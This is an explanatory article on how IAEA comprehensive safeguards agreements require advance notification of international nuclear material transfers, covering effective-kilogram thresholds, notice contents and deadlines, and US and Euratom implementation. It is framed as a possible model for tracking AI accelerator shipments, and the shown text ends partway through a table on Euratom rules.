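# Advance notice of international nuclear material transfers under IAEA safeguards, and an equivalent for AI accelerators

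## How nuclear material is tracked under a comprehensive safeguards agreement

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the intergovernmental organisation that checks whether States use their nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. It does this mainly through accountancy. States keep records of their uranium, plutonium and thorium, send the IAEA regular reports, and let inspectors compare the records with the material actually present. These records are weakest when material crosses a border, because it leaves one country's accounts and should then appear in another's, but can spend days or weeks in transit. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a State accepts IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful nuclear activities. Because of this gap in the records, the State must also notify the IAEA before a sizeable shipment leaves or arrives. This advance notification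 is for information, and the State does not have to wait for permission.

People who draft proposals for international agreements on AI are interested in the procedure because they face a similar record-keeping problem. An accelerator is a chip specialised for the computations used to train and run AI models, such as a data-centre GPU (graphics processing unit). Anyone checking compliance with limits on AI development would want to know roughly how many accelerators each country holds, and that count becomes inaccurate when chips cross a border without being recorded.

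### Why the treaty requires an agreement

The duty to have a safeguards agreement comes from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which entered into force on 5 March 1970. The treaty divides its parties into two classes, described in the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022). A nuclear-weapon State is one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The five nuclear-weapon States are China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Every other party is a non-nuclear-weapon State and promises in Article II not to make or acquire nuclear weapons.

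Article III provides for verification of that promise. The uranium and plutonium that fuel reactors can, with enough processing, be used in a bomb, so a State could break Article II using material it holds openly for peaceful purposes. Article III.1 therefore requires each non-nuclear-weapon State to conclude an agreement with the IAEA and accept safeguards on all "source or special fissionable material" in all its peaceful nuclear activities. Source material is roughly natural uranium, depleted uranium and thorium, and special fissionable material is roughly plutonium and enriched uranium. Article III.2 bars supplier States, including the nuclear-weapon States, from providing such material to a non-nuclear-weapon State unless the material will be under these safeguards.

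The five nuclear-weapon States are not required to accept safeguards, but all have concluded voluntary agreements with the IAEA, according to the IAEA's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016). A shipment from Canada to Japan therefore has a comprehensive agreement at both ends, while one from the United States to Japan has one only at the Japanese end.

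The IAEA's Board of Governors, its executive body of member States, affirmed in February 1992 that "all" nuclear material includes material a State should have declared but did not. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak research reactor in 1981, Americans who had recently worked as IAEA inspectors had said publicly that they could verify only what Iraq had declared. *INFCIRC 153 After 25 Years*, a study of the negotiating history, treats this as a misconception that contradicts the plain language of the text. The IAEA accepts, however, that comprehensive agreements alone give it limited tools for finding undeclared material. Advance notifications do little to help, because they come from the State whose conduct is in question, and a government that means to smuggle plutonium will not send one.

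### The standard text and the binding agreements

The model for these agreements is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). The text was first issued in 1971 and is better known as INFCIRC/153, its number in the IAEA's series of information circulars. Nobody signs INFCIRC/153 itself, and it is not binding on its own. According to a note on its title page, the Board asked the IAEA's Director General to use the material "as the basis for negotiating safeguards agreements". Most of its clauses begin "The Agreement should provide".

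The binding law is in each State's own agreement. The IAEA's *Standard Text of an Agreement* is a template for these agreements, with blanks for the State's name and "shall" in place of the "should" used in INFCIRC/153. For example, paragraph 12 of INFCIRC/153 recommends that an agreement provide for notification of transfers out of the State. Under Article 12 of the standard text, the State "shall give the Agency advance notification of intended transfers". The IAEA's *Agreement Between Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency*, in force since 15 May 1974, opens with the same recitals as the standard text, with Iran's name filled in.

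Article numbers can differ slightly between agreements because a State that had earlier safeguards agreements needs an extra article to suspend them, which shifts the numbering of the articles that follow. To avoid confusion, the IAEA's guidance cites the paragraph numbers of INFCIRC/153 instead.

Much of the practical detail is in separate Subsidiary Arrangements, which the State and the IAEA must also make under paragraph 39. These specify how the agreement's procedures are carried out, including forms and deadlines, and have a General Part for the State as a whole and an attachment for each facility. The two sides should try to have them in force within 90 days of the agreement's entry into force (paragraph 40), and can change them later without amending the agreement. The IAEA notes that the Board does not have to approve them. They vary from State to State, so two States with identical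 agreements may follow somewhat different reporting routines.

### How the accounts work

Under paragraph 7, each State must set up its own system to account for and control nuclear material. The State authority, a national or regional body, collects figures from the companies and laboratories that hold the material and reports them to the IAEA. IAEA inspectors then check those figures with their own measurements, but the agency does not keep any plant's primary accounts.

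The basic unit of these accounts is the material balance area. Paragraph 110 defines it as an area where it is possible to determine the quantity of nuclear material in every transfer in or out, and the stock inside when necessary. The area may be a whole facility or part of one. The IAEA's guide to reporting practice (2016) gives the example of a fuel fabrication plant with three such areas.

For each area the sum is simple:

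*material unaccounted for = (last physical inventory + increases − decreases) − new physical inventory*

The part in brackets is the book inventory, the amount that should be there. Suppose a store held 1,000 kilograms of uranium at the last count, and has since received 200 and shipped 150. The book inventory is 1,050 kilograms. If the next count finds 1,048, then 2 kilograms are unaccounted for. The difference may be due only to imprecise scales, so the IAEA's conclusion for each area must give the limits of accuracy along with the amount unaccounted for (paragraph 30).

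Exports and imports also enter this sum. Paragraph 107 lists imports as increases and exports as decreases. If a plant ships material abroad and forgets to record it, the next count will show a shortfall and prompt questions. But if someone steals 50 kilograms and records them as an export, the count will match the books. The false export can't be detected from the plant's own accounts alone, so the IAEA has to compare reported shipments with reported receipts, which it calls transit matching.

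The comparison uses batches, which are smaller than an area's whole stock. A batch is a portion of nuclear material that the operator handles as one unit for accounting and describes with a single set of specifications or measurements (paragraph 100). It can be loose powder or several separate items. The batch data consist of the total weight of each element and, where appropriate for plutonium and uranium, the isotopic composition. Operators record plutonium and enriched uranium in grams, and natural uranium, depleted uranium and thorium in kilograms. When a batch moves, the receiver measures it again, and any difference from the shipper's figure is entered separately in the accounts as a shipper/receiver difference.

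States report these movements in inventory change reports. Each report lists the increases and decreases in one material balance area by batch, with the date of each change and, as appropriate, the area the material came from and the area or recipient it went to (paragraph 64). The State must send the report as soon as possible, and no later than 30 days after the end of the month in which the change occurred or the operator established it (paragraph 63). States with little or no nuclear material can suspend most of the detailed procedures, including this one, by concluding a small quantities protocol.

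Under this deadline, the State can report a consignment that leaves on 1 March as late as 30 April, 60 days later. That is soon enough for bookkeeping but too late for an inspector to measure the material before it is packed.

### Where full safeguards begin

The full safeguards procedures begin when nuclear material of a composition and purity suitable for making fuel or for enrichment leaves the plant or process stage that produced it (paragraph 34(c)). They also begin when a State imports such material, or nuclear material from a later stage of the fuel cycle. Material past this point is known as 34(c) material. It includes uranium hexafluoride, the compound fed into enrichment plants, but normally not yellowcake, the concentrate that uranium mills sell. Safeguards do not apply to material in mining or ore processing (paragraph 33), and ore does not count as nuclear material (paragraph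 112).

The line is partly a political compromise. Werner Ungerer, who represented West Germany at the IAEA during the negotiations, listed it in *Safeguards* (1971) as one of the advantages for developing countries, because a country that only produces uranium and thorium minerals stays exempt.

The State's obligations to the IAEA are much lighter for material containing uranium or thorium that has left the mine but not yet reached the 34(c) point. When the State exports such material, directly or indirectly, to a non-nuclear-weapon State, it must inform the IAEA of the quantity, composition and destination (paragraph 34(a)). When it imports such material, it must report the quantity and composition (paragraph 34(b)). Neither rule applies to material for specifically non-nuclear purposes, such as making ceramics. The text sets no minimum quantity or deadline for either report.

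### Three reports that are easy to confuse

Suppose a mining company in Namibia sells yellowcake to a conversion plant in Canada. Both countries are non-nuclear-weapon States. Namibia reports the export under paragraph 34(a), and Canada reports the import under paragraph 34(b). Neither country has to notify the IAEA in advance, because the material has not reached the stage described in paragraph 34(c). If the buyer were in France, a nuclear-weapon State, Namibia would not have to report the export under paragraph 34(a) unless the yellowcake was on its way to a non-nuclear-weapon State.

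The Canadian plant now converts the yellowcake into uranium hexafluoride and sells it to an enrichment plant in the Netherlands. This is 34(c) material, so the other two reports apply. If the shipment exceeds one effective kilogram, Canada must send an advance notification of the export and the Dutch side must send one of the import. An effective kilogram is a weighted unit that counts plutonium at full weight and uranium according to its enrichment. The notifications give expected quantities and approximate dates, and do not alter the accounts. Once the material has moved, each side files an inventory change report with batch data, which updates the accounts to show a decrease in Canada and an increase in the Netherlands.

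Accounting reports and advance notifications are separate requirements, and sending one does not excuse a State from the other. If a buyer cancels after the State has notified the IAEA, the State's accounts do not change. A few grams of plutonium sent abroad for analysis may need no advance notification but will still appear in an inventory change report. The standard text covers accounting reports under the reports system (paragraphs 59 to 69) and advance notifications under international transfers (paragraphs 91 to 97).

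### How the earlier system handled transfers

The IAEA was safeguarding nuclear material before the NPT existed, and it had a stricter rule for exports. The rule is in the IAEA's *The Agency's Safeguards System (1965, as Provisionally Extended in 1966 and 1968)* (1968), or INFCIRC/66, which like its successor takes legal effect only through the agreements that incorporate it. Safeguards under INFCIRC/66 applied to particular things, such as a reactor that one State had supplied to another, or a given quantity of fuel and whatever plutonium the reactor made from it. Under paragraph 28, safeguarded material could not leave the State's jurisdiction until the IAEA had satisfied itself that at least one of four conditions held:

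- the material was going back to the State that originally supplied it;
- it was moving under an arrangement for which the IAEA could suspend safeguards, for instance for reprocessing;
- the IAEA had arranged to safeguard it in the receiving State;
- it would come under other safeguards there, generally consistent with the IAEA's own and acceptable to the IAEA (an option closed to material supplied through an IAEA project).

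In effect, the shipment waited for the IAEA. This makes sense when safeguards cover an item rather than a whole country, because the IAEA may permanently lose track of an item that goes to a country with no safeguards agreement.

The NPT called for broader safeguards agreements, and in April 1970 the Board set up a committee, open to all member States, to work out what they should contain. Nearly 50 States took part, and the committee met from June 1970 to 10 March 1971. The IAEA Bulletin's *Ready for Negotiation* (1971) reports that it held 82 meetings and reached consensus on every difficult point without a vote. The industrial countries had considerable bargaining power. According to Ungerer, some States with significant nuclear activities had signed the treaty but would ratify it only if they got a satisfactory safeguards agreement, because they feared that inspection would put their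 industries at a disadvantage against those of the nuclear-weapon States.

The outcome reflects both the wider scope and these worries. Safeguards now covered all nuclear material in a State's peaceful activities. In exchange, the committee set ceilings on routine inspection, normally confined inspectors to agreed points in a plant, and relied heavily on national accounting systems. Myron Kratzer of the US Atomic Energy Commission, writing alongside Ungerer, explained that if the IAEA had run the accounts itself, it would have needed far more resources than it had and intruded into plants more than was desirable. Ryukichi Imai of the Japan Atomic Power Company was less satisfied. He thought that delegates had not always shared the same understanding of what they were agreeing to, partly for lack of time, and that much therefore depended on the Subsidiary Arrangements.

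The committee gave up the old hold on exports. As the IAEA Bulletin summarised it, States would notify the IAEA after concluding their contracts, so that commercial interests need not suffer, and nothing the IAEA did should delay a shipment. Other rules limit the risk. If the buyer is another non-nuclear-weapon State in the NPT, its own comprehensive agreement will cover the material on arrival, and Article III.2 already forbids the seller to supply a non-nuclear-weapon State where safeguards will not apply. But the exporting State, not the IAEA, decides whether a shipment may go. The old hold survives in the item-specific agreements based on INFCIRC/66 that the IAEA still applies, chiefly in India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the NPT.

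## Which shipments must be notified in advance

A State must notify the IAEA before it exports or imports more than one effective kilogram of safeguarded nuclear material. It must also give advance notice of smaller shipments to or from the same State if they total more than that amount within three months (paragraphs 92 and 95). The duty covers only material described in paragraph 34(c), because full safeguards do not apply to less refined material.

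### The effective kilogram

An ordinary weight limit would make little sense here. A few kilograms of plutonium are enough for a bomb, while natural uranium is useless for one until somebody has enriched tonnes of it or made plutonium from it in a reactor. Paragraph 104 therefore converts each material into a common unit:

| Material | Effective kilograms | Weight that makes one effective kilogram |
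|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | weight in kg | 1 kg |
| Uranium enriched to 1% or more | weight in kg × enrichment² | 494 kg at 4.5%; 25 kg at 20%; 1.2 kg at 90% |
| Uranium between 0.5% and 1%, including natural uranium | weight in kg × 0.0001 | 10 tonnes |
| Depleted uranium at 0.5% or less | weight in kg × 0.00005 | 20 tonnes |
| Thorium | weight in kg × 0.00005 | 20 tonnes |

Enrichment is the share of the uranium's weight made up of uranium-235 and uranium-233 (paragraph 105), the isotopes that can sustain a chain reaction. The formula uses it as a fraction, so for 4.5%, a typical figure for power-reactor fuel, the multiplier is 0.045 × 0.045 = 0.002025. It therefore takes about 494 kilograms of such uranium to make one effective kilogram. In *Effective Kilogram*, the US Department of Energy (DOE) gives a smaller example, in which 10 kilograms of uranium at 3% come to 0.009 effective kilograms.

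INFCIRC/153 doesn't explain why the enrichment is squared. Multiplying the weight of the uranium by its enrichment once gives the weight of uranium-235, and multiplying again makes that uranium-235 count for less the more diluted it is. One kilogram of uranium-235 in 22 kilograms of reactor fuel at 4.5% enrichment counts as 0.045 effective kilograms. The same kilogram in 1.1 kilograms of uranium at 90% counts as 0.9, twenty times as much. This seems reasonable, since a bomb-maker would still have to enrich the reactor fuel but could use the 90% uranium more or less as it is.

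Below 1% enrichment, the formula uses fixed multipliers instead of squaring the enrichment. The two rules agree at exactly 1%, but the multipliers are stricter below it. Natural uranium has an enrichment of about 0.7%, so 10 tonnes would count as only half an effective kilogram under squaring. Twenty tonnes of depleted uranium at 0.3% would count as less than a fifth of one. The multipliers are probably stricter because a reactor can turn uranium-238, the main isotope in both materials, into plutonium. A notice for accelerators would need a comparable unit, because chips differ in performance much as uranium differs in enrichment.

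A normal delivery of reactor fuel is far above the threshold, but a single test or replacement assembly may fall below it. An assembly is the bundle of rods that operators load into a reactor as a single piece. If one assembly contains 460 kilograms of uranium enriched to 4.5%, it comes to about 0.93 effective kilograms, just below the threshold. At 4.7%, the same assembly would come to 1.02 effective kilograms and need a notice. A reload of 60 assemblies at 4.5% contains 27.6 tonnes of uranium and comes to about 56 effective kilograms.

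If the assembly comes out of a reactor with 4 kilograms of plutonium in it, the plutonium alone counts as 4 effective kilograms. The State would then have to give notice before sending that one assembly abroad for reprocessing, even though the remaining uranium is less enriched than when it arrived.

INFCIRC/153 also uses effective kilograms to define facilities and limit inspections. Any location that customarily uses more than one effective kilogram, the same amount as the notification threshold, counts as a facility (paragraph 106). The IAEA may make no more than one routine inspection a year at a facility whose stock and annual throughput are both five effective kilograms or less (paragraph 79).

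### How the threshold compares with a significant quantity

The IAEA plans its inspections using another measure, the significant quantity, which is the approximate amount of nuclear material from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded. It is 8 kilograms for plutonium. For uranium, it depends on whether the material is highly enriched, meaning at least 20% uranium-235, and the IAEA counts only the uranium-235 in enriched material.

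| Material | Amount at the notification threshold | Significant quantity | Threshold as a share of a significant quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 1 kg | 8 kg | 13% |
| Uranium at 90% | 1.1 kg of uranium-235 | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 4% |
| Uranium at 20% | 5 kg of uranium-235 | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 20% |
| Uranium at 4.5% | 22 kg of uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 30% |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | 10 tonnes | 100% |
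| Depleted uranium | 20 tonnes | 20 tonnes | 100% |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes | 20 tonnes | 100% |

The threshold is strictest for the material closest to use in a weapon. A State must give advance notice of a shipment of 90% enriched uranium that holds about a twentieth of a significant quantity, but it can ship almost a significant quantity of natural uranium without notice. Uranium enriched to only about 1% is an exception, because ten tonnes of it make one effective kilogram but contain 100 kilograms of uranium-235, a third more than a significant quantity. This exception probably matters little, since such material is still a long way from a weapon. The 60-assembly reload contains between 16 and 17 significant quantities.

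### Several small shipments within three months

Paragraph 92 also requires notice of successive exports to the same State within three months if each is below one effective kilogram but their total is above it. Without this rule, a State could avoid giving notice by dividing a large consignment into small ones. Paragraph 95 applies the same rule to imports from the same State.

Suppose a fuel company plans to send three consignments of uranium enriched to 4.5% to the same country, each of 200 kilograms, on 10 January, 14 February and 20 March. Each consignment is 0.405 effective kilograms, so the three total about 1.22, which is above the threshold of one effective kilogram. Because all three fall within three months, the exporting State has to notify the IAEA. If the third left on 20 April instead, no three-month period would contain all three, and the State would not have to notify. It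 would also not have to notify if the third left on the original date but went to a different country.

The rule adds up all shipments to the same State, whoever the buyers and sellers are. Three companies unaware of one another's shipments could each send 200 kilograms to the same country and together cross the threshold. The State authority has to notice when this happens. It can often do so through export licences, because it can ask for the details it needs in the application. A general licence makes this harder because it covers a larger quantity over a longer time. The IAEA's guide to reporting practice says it is essential in such cases that the authority hear of each export promptly.

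As worded, the rule adds together only shipments that are each below the threshold. If a State sends a reload of 56 effective kilograms in May and a single spare assembly to the same country in June, it has to announce the reload. It does not have to announce the spare assembly, because that shipment is below the threshold and there is no other small shipment to add to it.

#### When the later shipments were not planned

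INFCIRC/153 does not specify when the duty to notify arises for a series of shipments. The articles in the IAEA's standard agreement text apply where several shipments "are to be made" to the same State, or "are to be received" from it, so they cover planned shipments. If the fuel company already has all three consignments under contract in January, the State should notify the IAEA before the first one, even though that consignment would need no notice on its own.

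The IAEA's model wording for the Subsidiary Arrangements supports the same reading. For imports that exceed one effective kilogram only in combination, it ties the timing of the notice to the unpacking of the first shipment. That can only work if the importing State knows at the start which other shipments will follow.

American rules are more explicit. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear companies, sets them out in *Circumstances requiring advance notification*. The rule for a series of exports applies if the company "anticipates" two or more shipments to the same country within any period of 90 days. The matching rule for imports, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), requires a notice for each shipment if the expected total is above the threshold. Both rules depend on what each company expects, so two American companies that each planned to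 send 0.6 effective kilograms to the same country might both conclude that they had nothing to announce. The United States is a nuclear-weapon State with its own kind of agreement, so its rules do not determine what other States must do.

Now suppose the customer orders the third consignment only at the beginning of March. The State had no reason to notify the IAEA of the first two, and it cannot give advance notice of shipments that have already left. Paragraph 92 does not say so directly, but the most sensible reading is that the duty arises when the State learns of the third order, and that the notice should also mention the earlier consignments. The IAEA could not rely on the accounts to show all the earlier consignments in time, because the inventory change report for February is not due until 30 March, ten days after the third consignment leaves.

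A State can avoid the problem by notifying the IAEA of every transfer. According to the IAEA's guide, States may give notice of transfers below one effective kilogram, and some also announce shipments of material that has not reached the 34(c) stage. Paragraphs 92 and 95 allow a State and the IAEA to agree on different procedures.

A State could stay under the threshold despite the three-month rule by spacing its shipments just over three months apart. It could then import nearly 4 kilograms of plutonium a year from one supplier without advance notice, or nearly half a significant quantity. With two suppliers, it could import nearly a full significant quantity. These transfers would be legal if both sides entered them in their accounts. The IAEA would learn of them afterwards and would lose only the chance to check the material on its way.

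### Small shipments still enter the accounts

The single fuel assembly, at 0.93 effective kilograms, needs no advance notice, but both States must still enter it in their inventory change reports. The natural uranium that Iran imported in 1991 and did not report was also well below the threshold for advance notice.

States may combine very small amounts, such as laboratory samples, and report them as one inventory change, as specified in the Subsidiary Arrangements (paragraph 65). This reduces the number of entries in the accounts, but the samples are still accounted for.

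### Material outside the rule

Less refined material, such as most yellowcake, is the largest exclusion by weight. The exclusion depends on purity, however, and some mills produce concentrate pure enough for enrichment or fuel fabrication. The IAEA treats that concentrate as 34(c) material, so an export containing more than 10 tonnes of uranium in this form needs advance notice. If the grade is unclear, the State should consult the IAEA and can invite it to visit the site to settle the question. If the exporting State treats a consignment as 34(c) material, the importing State should too.

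Exempted material is a more complicated case. A State can ask the IAEA to lift safeguards from certain material, and the IAEA must agree if the conditions are met. Paragraph 36 covers three kinds of use or composition:

- gram quantities of plutonium or enriched uranium in the sensing parts of instruments;
- recoverable material in non-nuclear uses;
- plutonium in which more than 80% is the isotope plutonium-238.

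Paragraph 37 allows exemptions for any purpose, up to State-wide totals of 1 kilogram of plutonium and enriched uranium combined, 10 tonnes of natural uranium, 20 tonnes of depleted uranium and 20 tonnes of thorium. To count enriched uranium towards the first limit, the State multiplies its weight by the enrichment if the enrichment is 20% or more, and by five times the square of the enrichment if it is lower. The limit therefore allows about 99 kilograms of uranium enriched to 4.5%.

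A State cannot use exemption to export material unannounced. Paragraph 92 applies only to safeguarded material, but a State must bring exempted material back under safeguards before exporting it, and the material then counts towards the threshold. The IAEA makes one exception, for shipping containers that use depleted uranium as shielding. Companies send radioactive sources abroad in these containers and get the containers back. If a container returns without changing owner, neither country reports the uranium. If the recipient buys the container, the receiving State records the uranium as an import and can then request its own exemption.

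A State can also have safeguards ended altogether on material that nobody could practicably recover. The usual examples are thorium used in making fluorescent lamps and uranium used to colour glass. Once the IAEA agrees to end safeguards, paragraph 92 no longer applies to exports of these products.

Comprehensive agreements also allow military uses that the NPT does not forbid, such as fuel for submarine reactors. Under paragraph 14, the State and the IAEA can arrange for safeguards not to apply while the material is in such use. Paragraph 92 then does not cover the material, but the State must keep the IAEA informed of the total quantity and of any exports.

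The rules in paragraphs 91 to 97 do not bind nuclear-weapon States, which have no comprehensive agreements. Some report voluntarily. The IAEA's *Notification to the Agency of Exports and Imports of Nuclear Material* records that in July 1974 the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States told the agency they would supply information on their exports and imports from then on. An addendum to the document uses the same threshold, covering planned exports of more than one effective kilogram, for peaceful purposes, to any non-nuclear-weapon State.

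### States with small quantities protocols

Small quantities protocols suspend most of the detailed procedures for States with little or no nuclear material. The original version from the 1970s and the revised version in the IAEA's *The Standard Text of Safeguards Agreements* (2006) have different rules on advance notifications.

Each protocol lists the articles that remain in force. Because the agreements it modifies lack the article on suspending earlier safeguards agreements, Article 90 in the list means paragraph 91 of INFCIRC/153. With that correction, the position is:

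| Paragraphs of INFCIRC/153 | Subject | Original protocol | Modified protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91 | Responsibility for material in transit | In force | In force |
| 92–94 | Exports | Suspended | Suspended |
| 95–96 | Imports | Suspended | In force |
| 97 | Special reports of loss or delay during a transfer | Suspended | Suspended |

A State with the modified protocol therefore has to announce imports above the threshold but not exports. Paragraph 12, which sets a general requirement to notify the IAEA of exports, remains in force under both versions. But the details are in paragraphs 92 to 94, which the IAEA's guidance treats as binding only on States without a protocol. The gap left by paragraph 97 is narrower under the modified version, which keeps paragraph 68's general duty to make special reports.

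Under either protocol, the State must report its exports and imports of 34(c) material at least once a year, whatever their size or purpose. In its guide for these States, the IAEA says it would prefer more frequent reports. Annual reports are much less frequent than the monthly inventory change reports, so the agency may learn of an export many months after it happened.

The IAEA should miss few notifications because of the suspension, since these States may hold only very small stocks. Their limits are the same as those for exemptions in paragraph 37. The limit is exactly one effective kilogram each for plutonium, natural uranium, depleted uranium and thorium, and a fifth of one for uranium enriched to less than 20%. A State that stays within the limits will not normally have enough of any one material to make an export above the threshold.

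The weak point is checking that the State is really within the limits. Mayhew and Pirnavskaia (2022), in *How States Benefit from Amending or Rescinding Small Quantities Protocols*, note that the original protocol suspended both the initial report of nuclear material and the inspections that could have checked it. The IAEA had to accept that a State qualified unless it already had information to the contrary. The modified protocol restores the initial report and allows inspections, and it is closed to any State that has a nuclear facility or has decided to build one. In September 2005 the Board of Governors called the original text a weakness in the safeguards system and decided to approve only the modified text in future. States that already had the original keep it until they exchange letters with the IAEA to adopt the modified text or give up their protocol.

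## What the exporting and importing States must report, and when

For a shipment above the threshold, the exporting State and the importing State each send the IAEA their own notice. The exporter's notice should normally arrive at least two weeks before the plant packs the material. The importer's notice has a more flexible deadline and includes the date and place of unpacking. The States can write their notices separately but must agree on the point in the journey where responsibility for the material passes from one to the other (paragraph 91), because both notices must include it.

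### The exporting State's notice

Under paragraph 92, the exporting State notifies the IAEA after the companies sign their contract, and normally at least two weeks before the plant prepares the material for shipping. If a reactor operator orders fuel in January for packing in October, the State can wait until late September to send its notice. A notice sent in January might not be much use, because the plant may not yet know its packing dates.

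The notice must give:

- the identification of the material and, if possible, its expected quantity and composition;
- the material balance area it will come from;
- the State it is going to;
- the dates and places of preparation for shipping;
- the approximate dates of dispatch and arrival;
- the point at which the recipient State will assume responsibility, and the probable date.

Paragraph 92 lets the State leave out the quantity and composition if it cannot give them, and give only approximate dates for the journey. It makes no such allowance for the originating area, the destination State, or the dates and places of preparation. An inspector needs the originating area and the preparation dates and places to reach the right building before the material is packed.

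### The importing State's notice

Under paragraph 95, the importing State must notify the IAEA of the expected arrival "as much in advance as possible", and no later than the day the State assumes responsibility for the material. The paragraph doesn't fix a number of weeks, probably because the importer's schedule depends on the seller and the carrier.

This latest date depends on where the two States have agreed that responsibility for the material will pass, which can be any point up to its arrival at its destination. If responsibility passes when a ship is loaded in the exporter's port, the importing State must give notice before the voyage begins. The latest date is the day of delivery if responsibility passes at the gate of the power station, although the State must still give notice earlier if it can.

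The contents of the two notices overlap, and the IAEA's model forms add some details that INFCIRC/153 leaves out:

| | Export (paragraph 92) | Import (paragraph 95) | What the model forms add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Identification; expected quantity and composition, if possible | The same | Chemical and physical form, approximate number of items, type of container if available |
| Origin | Material balance area | Nothing | Shipping State, on the import form |
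| Destination | State | Place of delivery | Place of destination if known, on the export form |
| Handling | Dates and places of preparation for shipping | Date of unpacking | Material balance area or location where an inspector can verify the material |
| Journey | Approximate dates of dispatch and arrival | Expected date of arrival | Means of transport |
| Responsibility | Point of transfer and probable date | The same | Nothing |

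Paragraph 95 does not list the country the material is coming from, but the import form includes it. Without that entry, the IAEA would find it harder to match an import notice with the corresponding export notice.

### Why the deadlines depend on packing and unpacking

The notices exist so that the IAEA can check the material itself if necessary (paragraphs 93 and 96). An inspector at a fuel plant can count the assemblies, read their serial numbers and measure their enrichment while they are in storage. Once workers pack the assemblies into transport containers, the inspector can do little more than count the containers, unless the plant reopens them. Packing is also the natural time to attach a seal.

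A deadline based on the departure date would not protect this opportunity. If a plant packs its fuel on 1 March and the ship leaves on 1 April, a notice given two weeks before departure would reach the IAEA on 18 March, more than two weeks after the containers were closed.

In the importing State, inspectors can check the material when the recipient opens the containers. The arrival date matters less, because a power station may leave containers closed for weeks before it needs the fuel. The import notice must therefore give the intended date of unpacking as well as the date of arrival. The Subsidiary Arrangements, not INFCIRC/153 itself, set how long before unpacking the notice must arrive.

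### Forms and deadlines in the Subsidiary Arrangements

The IAEA offers States a model for these arrangements, the *Subsidiary Arrangement to the Agreement* (2017). In its General Part, Code 3.6 contains the deadlines for international transfers, and Codes 7.1 and 7.2 are the export and import forms. The pages with these codes are dated 12 March 1974, so the IAEA appears not to have changed the deadlines for decades.

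| Code | Transfer | When the notice must reach the IAEA |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6.1 | Export above one effective kilogram | Two weeks before preparation for shipment |
| 3.6.2 | Several small exports that together exceed one effective kilogram within three months | Two weeks before joint preparation, or at least two weeks before the preparation of each lot |
| 3.6.3 | Import above one effective kilogram | Not later than seven days before unpacking |
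| 3.6.4 | Several small imports that together exceed one effective kilogram within three months | Not later than seven days before the unpacking of the first shipment |

A State importing a series of small shipments can announce the later ones with the first, or separately, at least seven days before the recipient unpacks each of them.

The IAEA must receive the notice by these deadlines, so the company must inform the State authority early enough for the authority to complete the form, sign it and send it to Vienna.

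Importing States must also send the notice no later than the day they assume responsibility for the material, a limit set in paragraph 95 and repeated in a note to Code 3.6. An importer therefore has to meet whichever deadline comes first. The day responsibility passes will usually come first when material crosses an ocean under the importer's responsibility, but the seven-day deadline will come first when material arrives by lorry and the recipient unpacks it the next morning.

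In the IAEA's 2016 guidance for States, the summary of Code 3.6 sets the deadline for import notices at "not more than seven days" before unpacking, whereas the model text has "not later than seven days". Read literally, the guidance would let a State give notice the evening before unpacking but not two weeks ahead, which contradicts paragraph 95's call for as much notice as possible. The wording is almost certainly a mistake, and a State drafting its own rules should follow the model text.

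#### Urgent shipments

The two-week and seven-day deadlines are not absolute. Where keeping to them would delay shipment or unpacking, the State may give shorter notice by cable, telex or telephone and send the completed form afterwards. (The same document gives an email address for the IAEA, which a State would presumably use today.)

Suppose an operator finds four damaged assemblies during refuelling and orders replacements that the fuel plant can pack in five days. The four replacements contain about 3.7 effective kilograms, so the exporting State has to give notice, but it can call the IAEA the same day rather than delay the shipment for two weeks. The shorter notice is still meant to let the IAEA act, so a State that calls after the containers are closed has not complied.

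#### Shipments that travel separately

Both forms allow a State to combine shipments in one notice. For exports, the plant must prepare the shipments together for the same State, but they do not have to leave together. If a plant packs 60 assemblies in one week and sends them on two ships a month apart, the exporting State can announce both shipments in one notice. For imports, the recipient must expect to unpack the shipments together, whether or not they arrive together.

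The two States may therefore send different numbers of notices for the same fuel. In this example, the exporting State could send one, while the importing State would send two if the power station unpacks each consignment on arrival. The IAEA can't treat the difference as a sign that one State has failed to report something.

### How the duty reaches companies

A safeguards agreement binds the State, but a private company or utility holds the packing dates, so national law has to require it to report them to the State.

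#### The United States

In the United States, each company or other person subject to the country's safeguards agreements with the IAEA must notify the NRC in writing. For exports, this duty covers shipments for peaceful purposes to any non-nuclear-weapon State, directly or through another country. A shipment to France or the United Kingdom for use there needs no notice under this rule.

The US import rule is narrower than paragraph 95. An American company has to announce an import only if the material was under IAEA safeguards in the exporting country immediately before it left, as fuel from Japan would be. The IAEA already has such material in its accounts and needs to know where it went. Because the buyer may not know everything about the seller's plans, the NRC requires import notices only "to the fullest extent possible on the basis of available information".

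The NRC also requires notice of some movements inside the country. As a nuclear-weapon State, the United States opens only the civilian facilities on its Eligible Facilities List to IAEA safeguards. A company must notify the NRC before sending nuclear material to an American destination that is not on the list. The only exception is for samples below 0.01 effective kilograms each, which is about 5 kilograms for uranium enriched to 4.5%.

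#### The European Union

In the European Union, companies report to the European Commission, which runs the safeguards system of the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom). The current rules are in *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025), which replaced Regulation 302/2005 on 6 July 2025, according to the Commission's *New Euratom Safeguards Regulation* (2025). According to VATESI, Lithuania's nuclear regulator, the new forms for advance notifications apply only from 16 October 2028, and the old regulation's annexes, which contain the earlier forms, remain in force until then.

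An exporter's notice must reach the Commission at least 8 working days before the company packs the material (Article 23). An importer's notice must reach it at least 5 working days before unpacking, and no later than the day of receipt (Article 24). Both articles use the threshold of one effective kilogram, but they add up small consignments differently from INFCIRC/153:

| | INFCIRC/153 | Euratom regulation |
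|---|---|---|
| Period | 3 months | Any 12 consecutive months |
| Whose shipments count together | All shipments between the two States | Those of one installation |

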